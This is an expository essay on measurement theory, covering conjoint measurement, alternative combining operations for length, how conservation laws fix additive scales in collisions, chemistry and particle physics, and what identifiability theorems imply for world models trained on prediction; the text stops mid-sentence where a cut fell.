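Luce treats invariance under automorphisms as a necessary condition for a relation to be definable within a structure. This condition rules out little when the structure has few automorphisms. The only automorphism for the rule x + y + x²y² leaves every element in place, so every relation meets the condition. Ehtibar Dzhafarov has objected to using invariance to explain why physical laws do not depend on the choice of units. He holds that the traditional treatments need only the notion of truth. Luce reports that after long discussions neither had persuaded the other.

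### Additive scales without combining anything

In 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that fundamental measurement required operations like those on the pan balance. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory, additive conjoint measurement, that needs no such operation. It starts from things with two independent components and an ordering of the pairs of components.

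Luce and Narens give the example of an experimenter who fills jars with liquids and compares the contents on a balance. She doesn't know the density of any liquid or the volume of any jar, and she never puts two objects on the same pan. The ordering of liquid-jar pairs must meet two main conditions.

The first condition is independence, also called single cancellation. If syrup outweighs water in one jar, it must outweigh water in every jar. If one jar holds a greater weight of water than another, it must also hold a greater weight of every other liquid.

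The second is the Thomsen condition, a form of double cancellation. If a small jar of syrup balances a large jar of alcohol, and a medium jar of alcohol balances a small jar of water, then a medium jar of syrup must balance a large jar of water. This follows because each weight is density times volume. Multiplying the first two equations cancels the density of alcohol and the volume of the small jar, which appear on both sides. For example, with jars of 400, 500 and 600 ml, and densities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 g/ml for syrup, water and alcohol, each side weighs 480 g in the first balance, 400 g in the second and 600 g in the third. Luce and Tukey used a stronger version, with "at least as heavy as" in place of "balances".

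Independence can hold when the Thomsen condition fails. Luce and Narens give the example of pairs (x, y) ordered by xy + y². We would get this order by weighing full jars if x were the density of the contents, y were the volume, and each empty jar weighed y². The pair (1, 2) matches (5, 1) (both score 6), and (5, 3) matches (10, 2) (both score 24). The condition then requires (1, 3) to match (10, 1), but they score 12 and 11, so no choice of scales for x and y can represent this order as a product or a sum.

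When both conditions hold, along with versions of solvability and the Archimedean condition, the experimenter can use Eric Holman's construction as a substitute for concatenation. She chooses a reference liquid, say alcohol, and a reference jar. To "combine" syrup with water, she finds a jar that, when filled with alcohol, balances the reference jar filled with water. She then fills that jar with syrup and looks for the combination, which is a liquid that balances the syrup when it fills the reference jar.

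Water is 1.25 times as dense as alcohol, so the jar she finds is 1.25 times as large as the reference jar. Syrup is 1.5 times as dense as alcohol, so the combined liquid is 1.5 × 1.25, or 1.875, times as dense as alcohol. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The Thomsen condition makes this artificial operation associative, and the theorems about extensive measurement then apply to it, although no one has poured two liquids together.

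### The exponent that order leaves open

Conjoint measurement leaves more freedom than a balance does. Suppose an experimenter can observe only which of two moving bodies has more momentum, for example by braking both with the same force and seeing which takes longer to stop. She can represent the order by mass times velocity. A 2 kg body at 3 metres per second scores 6, and a 1 kg body at 5 metres per second scores 5. If she uses m² and v² instead, the scores are 36 and 25, but the order is the same. Raising both factors to the same positive power always preserves the order.

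She cannot change one exponent alone, because with m and v² the scores become 18 and 25, which reverses the order. The new order is that of kinetic energy, which she would see if she compared the bodies' stopping distances instead of their stopping times. So the order of momentum fixes the ratio of the two exponents but not their values. The mass factor is on a log-interval scale, which allows x → αxᵞ for any positive α and γ, so the code for a 4 kg body might be twice, four times or √2 times the code for a 2 kg body. The same ambiguity arises when someone tries to match a quantity between two models.

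Strapping bodies together removes the ambiguity if the two kinds of measurement satisfy a condition called distribution. Suppose body a at one speed matches body c at another, and b at the first speed matches d at the second. Then a and b strapped together at the first speed must match c and d strapped together at the second. For example, 2 kg at 3 metres per second matches 1 kg at 6, and 4 kg at 3 matches 2 kg at 6. Strapping together the bodies that move at the same speed gives 6 kg at 3 and 3 kg at 6, which match because both have a momentum of 18.

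Luce and Narens report that under distribution and a strong form of solvability, the additive scale of mass can serve as the mass factor in the product. The proof that an additive scale is fixed except for its unit helps to explain why. Given two speeds, let T(m) be the mass that has the same momentum at the second speed as m has at the first. T is increasing, and by distribution T(m₁ + m₂) = T(m₁) + T(m₂), so T must multiply mass by a constant. For speeds of 3 and 6 metres per second, that constant is 1/2.

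Among the powers of m, only m itself adds when bodies are strapped together, so squared masses no longer work as the factor. The mass and velocity factors share an exponent, so choosing m also fixes the velocity factor. The experimenter can then give 6 metres per second twice the value of 3 metres per second without combining any speeds.

In the same way, pouring the contents of jars together gives an additive scale of volume, which fixes the exponent for density even though densities do not add. An additive operation on one variable in a model could therefore fix the scale of another variable that has none.

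The velocity factor still depends on which attribute orders the pairs. If the experimenter had compared stopping distances, the same procedure would have assigned 6 metres per second four times the value it assigned to 3 metres per second, because kinetic energy varies with the square of velocity. To tell whether she has recovered velocity or its square, she needs a way to combine velocities as well, such as walking along a moving train. Once both factors have additive scales, the ratio of their exponents is an empirical fact. The exponents are equal for momentum, while for kinetic energy the exponent of velocity is twice that of mass.

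Distribution can fail even in physics. A ship that travels at half the speed of light for 2 seconds covers the same distance as one that travels at a quarter of the speed of light for 4 seconds. Combining each speed with itself by the relativistic rule gives 0.8 and about 0.47 of the speed of light. At these speeds, the ships would cover 1.6 and about 1.88 light-seconds in the same times. So rapidity, the scale that adds when speeds combine, cannot also be the factor that multiplies time to give distance. Luce concludes that a science need not use an additive representation if another fits better with the rest of that science.

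### Rods at right angles

The uniqueness theorem fixes the numbers for one way of combining objects, and the same objects may allow several. In *Basic Concepts of Measurement* (1966), the philosopher Brian Ellis proposed combining rods by laying them at right angles instead of end to end. The combined length is the distance between the free ends, so rods of 3 and 4 inches combine into 5 inches, because 9 + 16 = 25. If we lay each further rod at right angles to the line between the previous free ends, the operation satisfies the axioms for extensive measurement, and its additive scale is the square of length.

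The unit of this scale is the dinch. A 1-inch rod measures 1 dinch, a 2-inch rod 4 dinches and a 3-inch rod 9 dinches. The inch and dinch scales put all rods in the same order, and each is unique up to its unit, but no change of unit converts inches into dinches. Ellis held that only convenience and simplicity favour laying rods end to end.

Bozin (1998), in *Alternative combining operations in extensive measurement*, argues that the right-angle method is not a rival way of combining lengths. Her doctoral thesis, *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993), sets out two arguments. The first starts from theories that define a quantity by relations among objects. Many quantities can share an ordering, so the combining operation is the only conclusive way to tell one extensive quantity from another. Changing the operation therefore changes the quantity. The right-angle method doesn't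 measure length, though it may well measure something else. By Pythagoras's theorem, one candidate is the area of a square with the rod as its side.

Her second argument is for people who think that dinches do measure length, perhaps because they take length to exist independently of any operation. A science that used dinches would violate the present invariance principles of physics, and it is unclear whether any replacements would explain the phenomena as well. For example, whether a body moving 1 inch every second appears to accelerate would depend on where the measurement starts. Measured from its starting point, the body is 1, 4 and 9 dinches away after one, two and three seconds, so it seems to speed up, but each second's movement measured separately is 1 dinch.

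The first argument depends partly on how we use the word "length", and Ellis could reply that he uses it for whatever puts rods in that order. The second seems stronger because it gives empirical reasons for preferring one operation. On either view, an experimenter who found that a network's variable ranked rods correctly and added under some operation would not yet know that the variable was length.

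## How conservation across interacting parts fixes an additive scale

Ellis could choose whether to lay his rods end to end or at right angles, but we can't choose how two colliding bodies affect each other. If a quantity passes between bodies without loss, its sum over the bodies stays constant, and this can fix an additive scale without a pan balance. This could matter for world models because recordings of moving objects may contain many collisions but no weighings.

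### A constant total and a conserved sum

Conservation of energy can mean that one number for a whole system never changes, or that a sum over its parts never changes. Knowing only that a total is constant does not fix its scale, or even which values count as larger, because every function of a constant is also constant. If a sealed box has a constant total energy E of 8 joules, then E² stays at 64 and ln E stays at 2.08. Such a total can still help with prediction. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), a network trained on simulated collisions used total angular momentum to predict one particle's path from the other's, but the cube of that total would have worked equally well.

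An additively conserved quantity has a value for each part, and the sum of these values is the same before and after every interaction. Suppose energy is such a quantity, and we want to know which functions f of energy are too. If two bodies have energies x and y, and some interaction can leave all the energy with one of them, then

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) + f(0).

Let g(x) = f(x) − f(0). The equation becomes g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), which is Cauchy's functional equation again. Its increasing solutions are g(x) = αx with α > 0, so f(x) = αx + β, where β = f(0). This excludes squares, logarithms and every other curved function.

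Collisions cannot determine the constant β because they do not change the number of bodies, and each body contributes β both before and after. Collisions alone therefore fix energy on an interval scale. If bodies can also merge or split, β must be zero, because two bodies that merge contribute 2β before and only β afterwards. Then only the unit is free, as on a ratio scale.

### Masses from a collision

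Suppose a 1 kg body moving at 4 metres per second hits a 3 kg body at rest. The collision is elastic, meaning that no kinetic energy turns into heat or permanent deformation. The light body bounces back at 2 metres per second, and the heavy one moves forward at 2 metres per second.

| Quantity | 1 kg and 3 kg bodies before | Sum before | 1 kg and 3 kg bodies after | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
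| Velocity (m/s) | 4 and 0 | 4 | −2 and 2 | 0 |
| Speed (m/s) | 4 and 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Momentum (kg m/s) | 4 and 0 | 4 | −2 and 6 | 4 |
| Kinetic energy (J) | 8 and 0 | 8 | 2 and 6 | 8 |
| Kinetic energy squared | 64 and 0 | 64 | 4 and 36 | 40 |

Squared energies rank the bodies in the same order as energies do, but their sum falls from 64 to 40. The sum of the speeds stays at 4, but only by coincidence. If the 3 kg body moves at 4 metres per second and hits the 1 kg body at rest, they leave at 2 and 6 metres per second, so the sum rises from 4 to 8. A single interaction can make the wrong quantity look conserved, which is why the definition refers to every interaction.

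An experimenter can also find the ratio of the masses from the velocities alone. If each body has a fixed number m, and the sum of m times velocity stays the same, then 4m₁ = −2m₁ + 2m₂, so m₂ is three times m₁. In general, the masses are inversely proportional to the sizes of the velocity changes, which here are 6 and 2.

*Various representations of the quantity Newton called inertial mass* (Fry and Musielak, 2012) traces this method to Saint-Venant in 1845. In 1867 Ernst Mach proposed a similar definition, based on the accelerations that two bodies give each other. Newton had defined the quantity of matter by density and volume, and Mach objected that density is itself mass per unit volume. He wrote that a true definition could come "only from the dynamical relations of bodies" (quoted in *Quantity of Matter or Intrinsic Property*, 2015).

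Conservation also determines the exponent, which the order of momentum alone does not. Replacing m and v with m² and v², while keeping the sign of v, preserves the order, but the sum is no longer conserved. It is 16 before the collision and 32 after it.

One collision gives a mass ratio for only one pair of bodies, which isn't enough to define a scale. Nordmann (2026), in *Newton's Second Law*, notes that definitions like Mach's work only if the ratios are consistent across interactions. For example, if b has three times the mass of a, and c has twice the mass of b, then a collision between a and c must show that c has six times the mass of a. *A rigorous definition of mass in special relativity* sets similar conditions for measuring mass with a spring. The result must not depend on the body's position or velocity, and mass ratios must not depend on the choice of spring or standard mass.

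Even consistent mass ratios do not guarantee that masses add. *Physical Determination of the Action* (2013) considers a collision between a unit body and two identical unit bodies bound together. Under Mach's definition, the pair has some mass, but only an experiment can show whether it is 2. The masses add if momentum is conserved as a sum over all three bodies. Bound bodies a and b undergo the same change in velocity, Δv, so their combined momentum changes by (mₐ + m_b)Δv, and the third body's momentum must change by the opposite amount. The pair therefore behaves as one body of mass mₐ + m_b. This would explain why Perry's 2 kg and 3 kg parts move together as a 5 kg body, but it leaves open why momentum sums over parts.

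Nordmann derives the additivity of weight on a pan balance from a related principle, the impossibility of perpetual motion. Suppose stone x does not outweigh stone y, and y does not outweigh stone z, but x outweighs z. Someone could then exchange the stones in a cycle that returned each to its starting height and also lifted another weight, and could repeat this forever. Similar arguments rule out violations of monotonicity and positivity. Nordmann assumes the Archimedean condition and that any two objects can be combined.

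### Which functions of velocity balance

A gas has a richer variety of collisions than two bodies on a track. Suppose all its particles have the same mass, and let g be some function of a particle's velocity. In a collision that changes velocities v and w into v′ and w′, the sum of g stays the same if

g(v) + g(w) = g(v′) + g(w′).

Boltzmann was the first to work out which functions satisfy this equation in every elastic collision. Anwasia and Arsénio (2024), in *Quantized collision invariants on the sphere*, give the modern statement of the theorem. If the particles move in two or more dimensions, the only solutions are

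g(v) = A + B·v + C|v|².

Here A and C are constants and B is a fixed vector, so g combines a constant, the components of momentum and the kinetic energy. The theorem assumes that every collision that conserves total momentum and kinetic energy can occur. Boltzmann's proof required g to be twice differentiable, but g now only has to be measurable, a condition met by practically any function someone could write down.

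When a particle hits another of equal mass at rest and the two leave with velocities a and b, conservation of momentum makes the incoming velocity a + b, and conservation of energy gives |a + b|² = |a|² + |b|². By Pythagoras's theorem, a and b are therefore at right angles. For example, a particle arriving at 5 metres per second could leave at 3, with the other moving off perpendicular to it at 4.

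1. Let h(v) = g(v) − g(0). Then h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b) whenever a and b are perpendicular.
2. Split h into an even part, which is the same for v and −v, and an odd part, which changes sign. Both parts obey the same rule.
3. If a and b have equal speeds, a + b is perpendicular to both a − b and b − a. Adding these gives 2a and 2b respectively. The even part has the same value for a − b and b − a, so it has the same value for 2a and 2b. It therefore depends only on speed.
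4. Write the even part as k(|v|²). The rule for perpendicular velocities now becomes k(x + y) = k(x) + k(y), so k multiplies |v|² by a constant.
5. The odd part turns out to add for all pairs of velocities. *Rigorous derivation of a ternary Boltzmann equation for a classical system* (2019) proves this with the help of a third velocity perpendicular to both. Cauchy's equation then makes the odd part B·v.

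The numbers 3, 4 and 5 also appeared in Ellis's right-angle method for rods. Ellis could choose whether to use a scale of squares, but here the collisions require one.

When fewer kinds of collision are possible, more functions of velocity have a conserved sum. Equal particles that collide elastically on a line can only keep or swap their velocities, so the sum of any function of velocity is conserved. Anwasia and Arsénio study a gas near absolute zero in which all the relevant particles have the same speed. In three or more dimensions, the only functions g(v) whose sum is conserved have the form A + B·v. In two dimensions, only particles that meet head-on can leave in new directions, so g(v) + g(−v) need only be constant, and the cube of a velocity component is conserved along with the component itself.

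If the particles have different masses, the conserved sums also fix the ratios of those masses. The first part of *Linearized Boltzmann Collision Operator* (2022) finds that in a mixture of gases, the number of molecules of each kind is conserved. Total momentum and kinetic energy are also conserved, and the mass of each kind of molecule is a coefficient in both sums.

### Reactions as linear equations

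Objects can appear and disappear in a chemical reaction, which removes the freedom to add a constant to each of them. When hydrogen burns, two molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen become two of water:

2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O.

Suppose we assign numbers h, o and w to the three kinds of molecule so that the totals balance. The only condition is 2h + o = 2w, which is one equation in three unknowns, so the solutions form a plane.

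| Quantity | H₂ | O₂ | H₂O | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atoms | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Oxygen atoms | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All atoms | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass (rounded atomic units) | 2 | 32 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| Mass squared | 4 | 1,024 | 324 | 1,032 | 648 |

Every solution is a multiple of the hydrogen count plus a multiple of the oxygen count. Mass is the hydrogen count plus 16 times the oxygen count, so mass and its multiples are only some of the solutions. Adding 5 to every molecule's number would break conservation, because it would add 15 to the total before the reaction and 10 to the total after it.

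The same method works for any list of reactions. We write each reaction as a vector r of the amounts of each substance it uses up, with products counted as negative, so burning hydrogen is (2, 1, −2) for hydrogen, oxygen and water. A quantity q balances if its dot product with r is zero. The quantities that balance in every reaction form the null space of the matrix whose rows are these vectors, and its dimension is the number of substances minus the number of independent reactions. Valdés-Pérez, Zytkow and Simon (1993), in *Scientific Model-Building as Search in Matrix Spaces*, used matrices of this kind to unify several earlier programs for scientific discovery.

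If the null space has one dimension, all the conserved quantities are multiples of one another, so the data fix a ratio scale except for its sign, which only an ordering can determine. This would happen if one molecule of oxygen could turn into 16 of hydrogen. Atom counts would no longer be conserved, and only multiples of mass would be, if we ignore the mass defect, the small change in total mass in real nuclear reactions.

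With two dimensions, we can replace the counts H and O with aH + bO and cH + dO, provided that ad − bc is not zero. For example, the total number of atoms and the mass together contain the same information as the two counts. In general, any invertible linear mixture of the independent quantities fits the data equally well.

Each mixture is still additive, because any weighted sum of H and O adds over molecules if H and O both do. So someone who found such a variable in a world model could add its values without knowing whether it represented hydrogen, mass or a quantity with no familiar name.

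### Inferring particle numbers from reactions

To explain why certain reactions never occur, particle physicists assigned numbers to particles so that the totals balanced in the reactions they observed but not in the missing ones. Valdés-Pérez (1994), in *Algebraic Reasoning About Reactions*, treated finding such conserved properties as a task for a computer program.

In *Systematic Induction and Parsimony of Phenomenological Conservation Laws*, Valdes-Perez and Erdmann (1994) used a program to infer conservation laws from both observed and unobserved reactions. They applied it to historical data on the discovery of strangeness, a property of some particles. They proved that if any set of conservation laws can account for the data, a single law is enough.

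A finite list of forbidden reactions cannot show how many separate quantities are conserved, because some single weighted sum of atom counts will rule out every reaction on the list. Suppose one forbidden reaction would create a hydrogen atom and another would destroy an oxygen atom. The quantity H + 1,000O rules out both. It would miss a reaction that created 1,000 hydrogen atoms and destroyed one oxygen atom, but different weights would rule out all three.

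Schulte (2001), in *Inferring Conservation Laws in Particle Physics*, uses a stricter criterion and chooses laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. This amounts to finding a full set of independent quantities in the null space. Schulte shows that no method is guaranteed to find a correct theory of particle reactions without further assumptions. But if some set of conservation laws is correct and every particle is detectable, the strict method finds a correct set after at most n revisions, where n is the number of kinds of particle. Each revision requires a reaction that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, and there can be at most n such reactions.

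One observed reaction can therefore imply that the conservation laws allow many others. Schulte (2008), in *How Particle Physics Cut Nature At Its Joints*, gives the example of two protons that collide and produce two protons and a neutral pion. The protons' values cancel, so the pion must have the value zero for every conserved quantity of this kind. So these laws allow two colliding protons to produce any number of neutral pions.

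Schulte and Drew (2018), in *Algorithmic Derivation of Additive Selection Rules and Particle Families from Reaction Data*, applied the method to 193 particles and 205 reactions, mostly common decays. Because particles decay only into lighter ones, decays of different particles always give independent equations. Of the 193 particles, 182 have known decays, so there could be at most 11 independent conserved quantities. The program found a null space with five dimensions, spanned by these quantities:

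- electric charge
- baryon number, which counts protons, neutrons and related particles, with antiparticles counted as negative
- electron number, muon number and tau number, which do the same for the three families of leptons, the class of particles that includes electrons and neutrinos.

Any weighted sum of conserved quantities is also conserved. Schulte notes that physicists could, for example, replace baryon number with the sum of baryon number and muon number and make the same predictions.

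To narrow the choice, Schulte and Drew look for sets of quantities in which no particle has a nonzero value for more than one quantity. They prove that if such a set exists, any equivalent set with this property can differ only in the unit and sign of each quantity. This restores a separate ratio scale for each quantity, up to sign. Electric charge does not meet the condition, because a proton has both charge and baryon number, so they take charge as given. The program then recovers the other four quantities, up to sign, by minimizing the sum of their absolute values. Its input identifies particles only by their positions in a list.

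Reaction data alone do not justify preferring separate families. Schulte argues that such families may have independent support, as baryons do from the quark model, in which they are exactly the particles made of three quarks.

In chemistry, substances may not fall into separate families. Water contains both hydrogen and oxygen, and no two independent quantities that balance when hydrogen burns divide H₂, O₂ and H₂O into groups that do not overlap. The method in Schulte and Drew (2010), *Discovery of Conservation Laws via Matrix Search*, can still look for the smallest numbers that balance, and they interpret the results for chemical reactions as counts of atoms. But for this reaction alone, two sets of whole numbers for H₂, O₂ and H₂O tie as the smallest. Both sets contain (1, 0, 1), along with either (0, 2, 1) or (1, −2, 0). Only (0, 2, 1) gives the oxygen count, and we need more data or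 a rule against negative counts to choose it.

*Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI* (Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo, 2025) used less detailed data, a table that records only whether one particle ever appears among another's decay products. The analysis largely separated baryons from mesons, another class of particles, and separated baryons from antibaryons when the table covered later stages of decay. The table does not record how many of each product appear, so it cannot be used to check whether totals balance. A particle's position in the resulting plot shows which group it belongs to, but there is no reason to expect positions to add.

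### When the sums fail to balance

A total may fail to balance because the quantity is not conserved, or because some part of the system is missing from the data. Physicists inferred that neutrinos exist before detecting them directly, and Schulte's *Simultaneous Discovery of Conservation Laws and Hidden Particles With Smith Matrix Decomposition* shows how a program can make similar inferences.

In Schulte's example, experimenters observe K → μ and K + K → K + K + μ + μ. If they have detected every particle, the second reaction gives μ the value zero, and the first then gives K zero as well. Conservation would then allow K + K → μ. If that reaction never occurs, a hidden particle can explain why. Suppose K and μ each have the value 1, and the second reaction also produces an unseen particle with the value −2. Both observed reactions then balance, but K + K → μ can't, because the total is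 2 before the reaction and odd afterward, however many hidden particles it produces. Applied to real reactions, the method shows that an electron antineutrino is needed, in agreement with the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics.

Positing hidden particles could also rescue a false law. Schulte argues that this has a limit, because after enough failed predictions every conservation theory would be inadequate.

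Outside influences can also distort the totals. Suppose that after the collision between the 1 kg and 3 kg bodies, a rough patch of floor slows the 3 kg body from 2 to 1.5 metres per second before the experimenter measures it. She now measures velocity changes of −6 and 1.5 metres per second, so she calculates a mass ratio of 4 instead of 3. The mathematician Gian Antonio Maggi, in an undated letter catalogued in *Il Fondo Gian Antonio Maggi* (2018), objected that no two bodies can be isolated from everything else, so Mach's rule cannot be an experimental principle. He instead considered bodies joined by a thread over a pulley, so that the definition would allow for outside forces.

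Even in an isolated system, some energy may belong to no single body. Suppose a light spring sits between the two colliding bodies. When it is most compressed, both bodies move at 1 metre per second, with a total kinetic energy of 2 joules, and the other 6 joules are in the spring. If we count only the two bodies, the total goes from 8 to 2 and back to 8. We could treat the spring as a third part, but the gravitational energy of two bodies depends on the distance between them, so there is no obvious way to divide it between the bodies. Adding up the energies of the individual bodies is reliable only when they are far enough apart that their interaction energy is negligible.

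If friction between the bodies instead makes them stick together, they both move at 1 metre per second, and 6 joules of kinetic energy turn into internal energy, mostly heat. The second part of *Linearized Boltzmann Collision Operator* finds that when molecules can store energy internally, the conserved sum is kinetic energy plus internal energy. A variable that depends only on mass and velocity would therefore miss part of the total. Momentum still sums to 4, and the velocity changes of −3 and 1 still give a mass ratio of 3.

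Some conservation laws are only approximate. For example, a muon neutrino can turn into a tau neutrino, which changes muon number. Schulte and Drew expect that adding certain rare decays to their data would leave only charge, baryon number and total lepton number (the sum of the electron, muon and tau numbers). Adding reactions that violate baryon number would leave only charge and the difference between baryon number and total lepton number.

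A quantity can be additive without being conserved. In Lieb and Yngvason's construction, the entropies of two systems placed side by side add, but total entropy rises in irreversible changes. Looking for conserved sums would therefore miss entropy.

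## What training on prediction can recover in theory

The experimenters described so far could see which objects they were combining or which bodies collided. A network trained on video receives only pixel values, so it has to find the variables behind them as well as a scale for each one. We can read identifiability theorems, which address this problem, as uniqueness theorems. When two laboratories weigh the same objects, a function h converts one set of numbers into the other, and a uniqueness theorem lists the possible functions h. In an identifiability theorem, h converts the true latent variables into the network's codes, and the theorem lists every h that fits the data and the training objective. If g turns latent values z into observations and the encoder f turns observations into codes, then h(z) = f(g(z)).

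### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) attempts to recover latent variables, assumed to be statistically independent, from observations that mix them. This can work when the mixing is linear. For nonlinear mixing, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless we restrict the mixing functions.

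*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recalls that, given any two variables, we can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, the mass and volume of stones are dependent, because heavy stones tend to be large. We can replace each stone's volume with its percentile among stones of the same mass. A stone of median volume for its mass then scores 50 whether it weighs 1 kg or 100 kg, so the percentile is independent of mass. Mass and this percentile are therefore a pair of independent components. We could also keep volume and replace each stone's mass with its percentile among stones of the same volume. This gives another pair of independent components, and independence gives no reason to prefer either pair.

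The shape of a variable's distribution doesn't help, because a function of that variable alone can give it any distribution we like.

### What known dynamics leave open

Data that unfold over time contain more information. Let m be the rule that takes the latent state at one step to the state at the next, and suppose that someone knows this rule and wants codes that obey it. Encoding the next state gives h(m(z)), and applying the rule to the current code gives m(h(z)), so

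h(m(z)) = m(h(z)).

Mathematicians say that h commutes with m. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) proves that if the observations preserve all information about the state, the invertible functions that commute with m are exactly the ones that the data cannot rule out. These functions play the same role as the automorphisms of a measurement structure.

If the bucket gains 1 kg of water at every step, the condition is h(z + 1) = h(z) + 1. This is satisfied by h(z) = z, but also by z + 0.1 sin(2πz), or z plus any other distortion that repeats every kilogram. Luce's balance, which could not detect differences of a gram or less, left the same kind of freedom. If the bucket sometimes gains √2 kg instead, the distortion must also repeat every √2 kg, and the only continuous functions that repeat at both intervals are constants. So h(z) = z + c. The zero is still undetermined,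 but the rule "add 1 kg" fixes the unit. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a system that follows several different rules is easier to identify, because h has to commute with all of them.

A rule that changes nothing commutes with every h, so it gives no information about the scale. The mass of a rigid crate follows such a rule because it is the same in every frame.

A network usually has to learn the rule as well, which creates a second kind of freedom. Ahuja and colleagues say that one rule can produce the same results as another if recoding the latents turns the first into the second. In their example, adding numbers gives the same result as multiplying their exponentials and taking the logarithm. A network that can learn either rule can therefore use an additive or a multiplicative code for mass.

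Restricting the permitted rules removes this freedom. Suppose that each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds an offset that varies over time, and that the network can learn only rules of this form. Ahuja and colleagues show that, with enough different offsets and a regularity condition, the latents are determined up to a linear function plus a constant. For a single latent, this is an interval scale. But the network did not discover the additive structure from the data, because whoever chose the permitted rules supplied it.

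### Recovery up to rotation in a Gaussian world

Klindt and colleagues (May 2026) make assumptions about statistics instead of restricting the rule the network can learn. They study LeJEPA, a method for training joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by matching the codes of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, without reconstructing the pixels.

Their Gaussian world has N independent latent variables, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The latent state z′ behind the second observation is

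z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh standard normal noise. The state drifts back towards zero while noise pushes it around, so its overall distribution never changes. The function g that produces the observations is unknown and may be highly nonlinear.

The encoder minimises the average squared distance between the codes h(z) and h(z′). Giving every observation the same code would reduce this distance to zero, so LeJEPA also pushes the distribution of the codes towards a standard normal. The theory assumes that the codes follow that distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that the average squared distance is then at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it equals this bound only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

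Suppose there is one latent, z, and one code with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss equals 2 minus twice the correlation between the two codes, so the best code is the most predictable one. We can write any such code as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal.

| Part of the code | Function of z | Correlation between the two observations | Value for ρ = 0.9 |
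|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | ρ | 0.9 |
| Quadratic | (z² − 1)/√2 | ρ² | 0.81 |
| Cubic | (z³ − 3z)/√6 | ρ³ | 0.729 |

The quadratic row holds because, given z, the average of z′² − 1 is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which equals ρ²(z² − 1). Parts of different degree don't correlate across the two observations, so the correlation of the whole code is an average of the values in the last column, weighted by each part's share of the variance. Any nonlinear part lowers this average and raises the loss. A purely linear code has a correlation of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2. If a cubic part makes up 10% of the variance, the correlation falls to 0.883 and the loss rises to 0.234.

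With several latents, each code must therefore be a linear combination of the latents. The codes are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, so Q can only rotate or reflect the latents.

The argument holds only if the latents change at similar speeds. If one has ρ = 0.95 and another has ρ = 0.9, the quadratic part of the slower latent has a correlation of 0.95², or 0.9025, slightly higher than the 0.9 of the faster one's linear part. An encoder with two codes would then represent the slower latent twice and lose the faster one. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in experiments.

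Zhang and colleagues extend the result to worlds with actions. They assume that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. Again, the least predictable linear part must be more predictable than any nonlinear alternative. Recovering the effect of actions also requires data in which different actions are taken in the same state. If a robot always pushes each crate with a force proportional to its mass, no amount of data can separate the effect of the force from that of the mass.

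### Why other worlds give only order

The converse theorem is that if every optimal code is linear, the latents must be Gaussian. It applies to worlds in which the latents are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each changes by a function of its current value plus independent noise. The theorem fixes only the mean and covariance of the codes, and does not require the codes to be normally distributed.

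The proof treats the latent as changing continuously. Let p be its probability density and K the strength of the noise. The most predictable function φ then satisfies

K(φ″ + (ln p)′φ′) = −λφ

for some positive number λ. If φ(z) = z is a solution, then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1, so (ln p)′ = −λz/K. Integrating gives ln p = −λz²/2K plus a constant, which is the logarithm of a Gaussian density.

For other densities, φ is curved, but Klindt and colleagues note that it always either rises throughout or falls throughout. So in general, φ is guaranteed to give only an ordinal scale, which may be reversed. Suppose the mass m of water in a tank wanders at random between 0 and 10 kg, spends equal time at every level and turns back at the ends. The most predictable function is −cos(πm/10), up to sign and scale. Its values at 0, 2.5 and 5 kg are −1, −0.71 and 0, so the second 2.5 kg changes the code more than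 twice as much as the first. A different distribution of masses would produce a different curve.

The converse holds for latents in ordinary flat space. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* that latents spread uniformly over a sphere, such as viewing directions, can also be recovered up to rotation or reflection if the training method spreads the codes uniformly over a sphere too. This extends the guarantee to directions but not to mass, which ranges over the positive numbers rather than a sphere.

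### Imperfect training and planning

No real network reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error in the Gaussian world. Let δ be the loss in excess of what a linear code with the same variance would have, and ε the distance between the covariance of the codes and its target. Then for some rotation or reflection Q, the average squared distance between h(z) and Qz is at most

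D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

The code with a 10% cubic part has δ = 0.034 and ε = 0, so D = 0.19 and the bound is 0.23. Its actual error is 0.10. The denominator comes from the gap between ρ and ρ², which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 0 or 1, so the same excess loss is then compatible with a much larger nonlinear part.

Their final theorem is that planning in the codes gives the same best actions and the same cost as planning in the true latents, if h(z) = Qz and the cost of each state and action is unchanged by any rotation. This covers an agent that tries to get as close as possible to a goal state, because rotating both the state and the goal leaves the distance between them unchanged. It does not cover an instruction to raise the first true latent if the planner raises the first code instead, since that code may be a mixture of all the latents.

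### Undoing the rotation

No test of the codes' distribution can reveal such a mixture, because rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged. *DSReg* instead uses how observations depend on the codes. Suppose latent z₁ affects pixels 1 and 2, and z₂ affects pixels 2 and 3, which makes four dependencies. If the codes are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, each affects all three pixels, which makes six. The method estimates these dependencies from an already trained encoder and looks for the rotation that makes them as sparse as possible.

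In theory, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every latent up to its sign and its place in the list, under two conditions:

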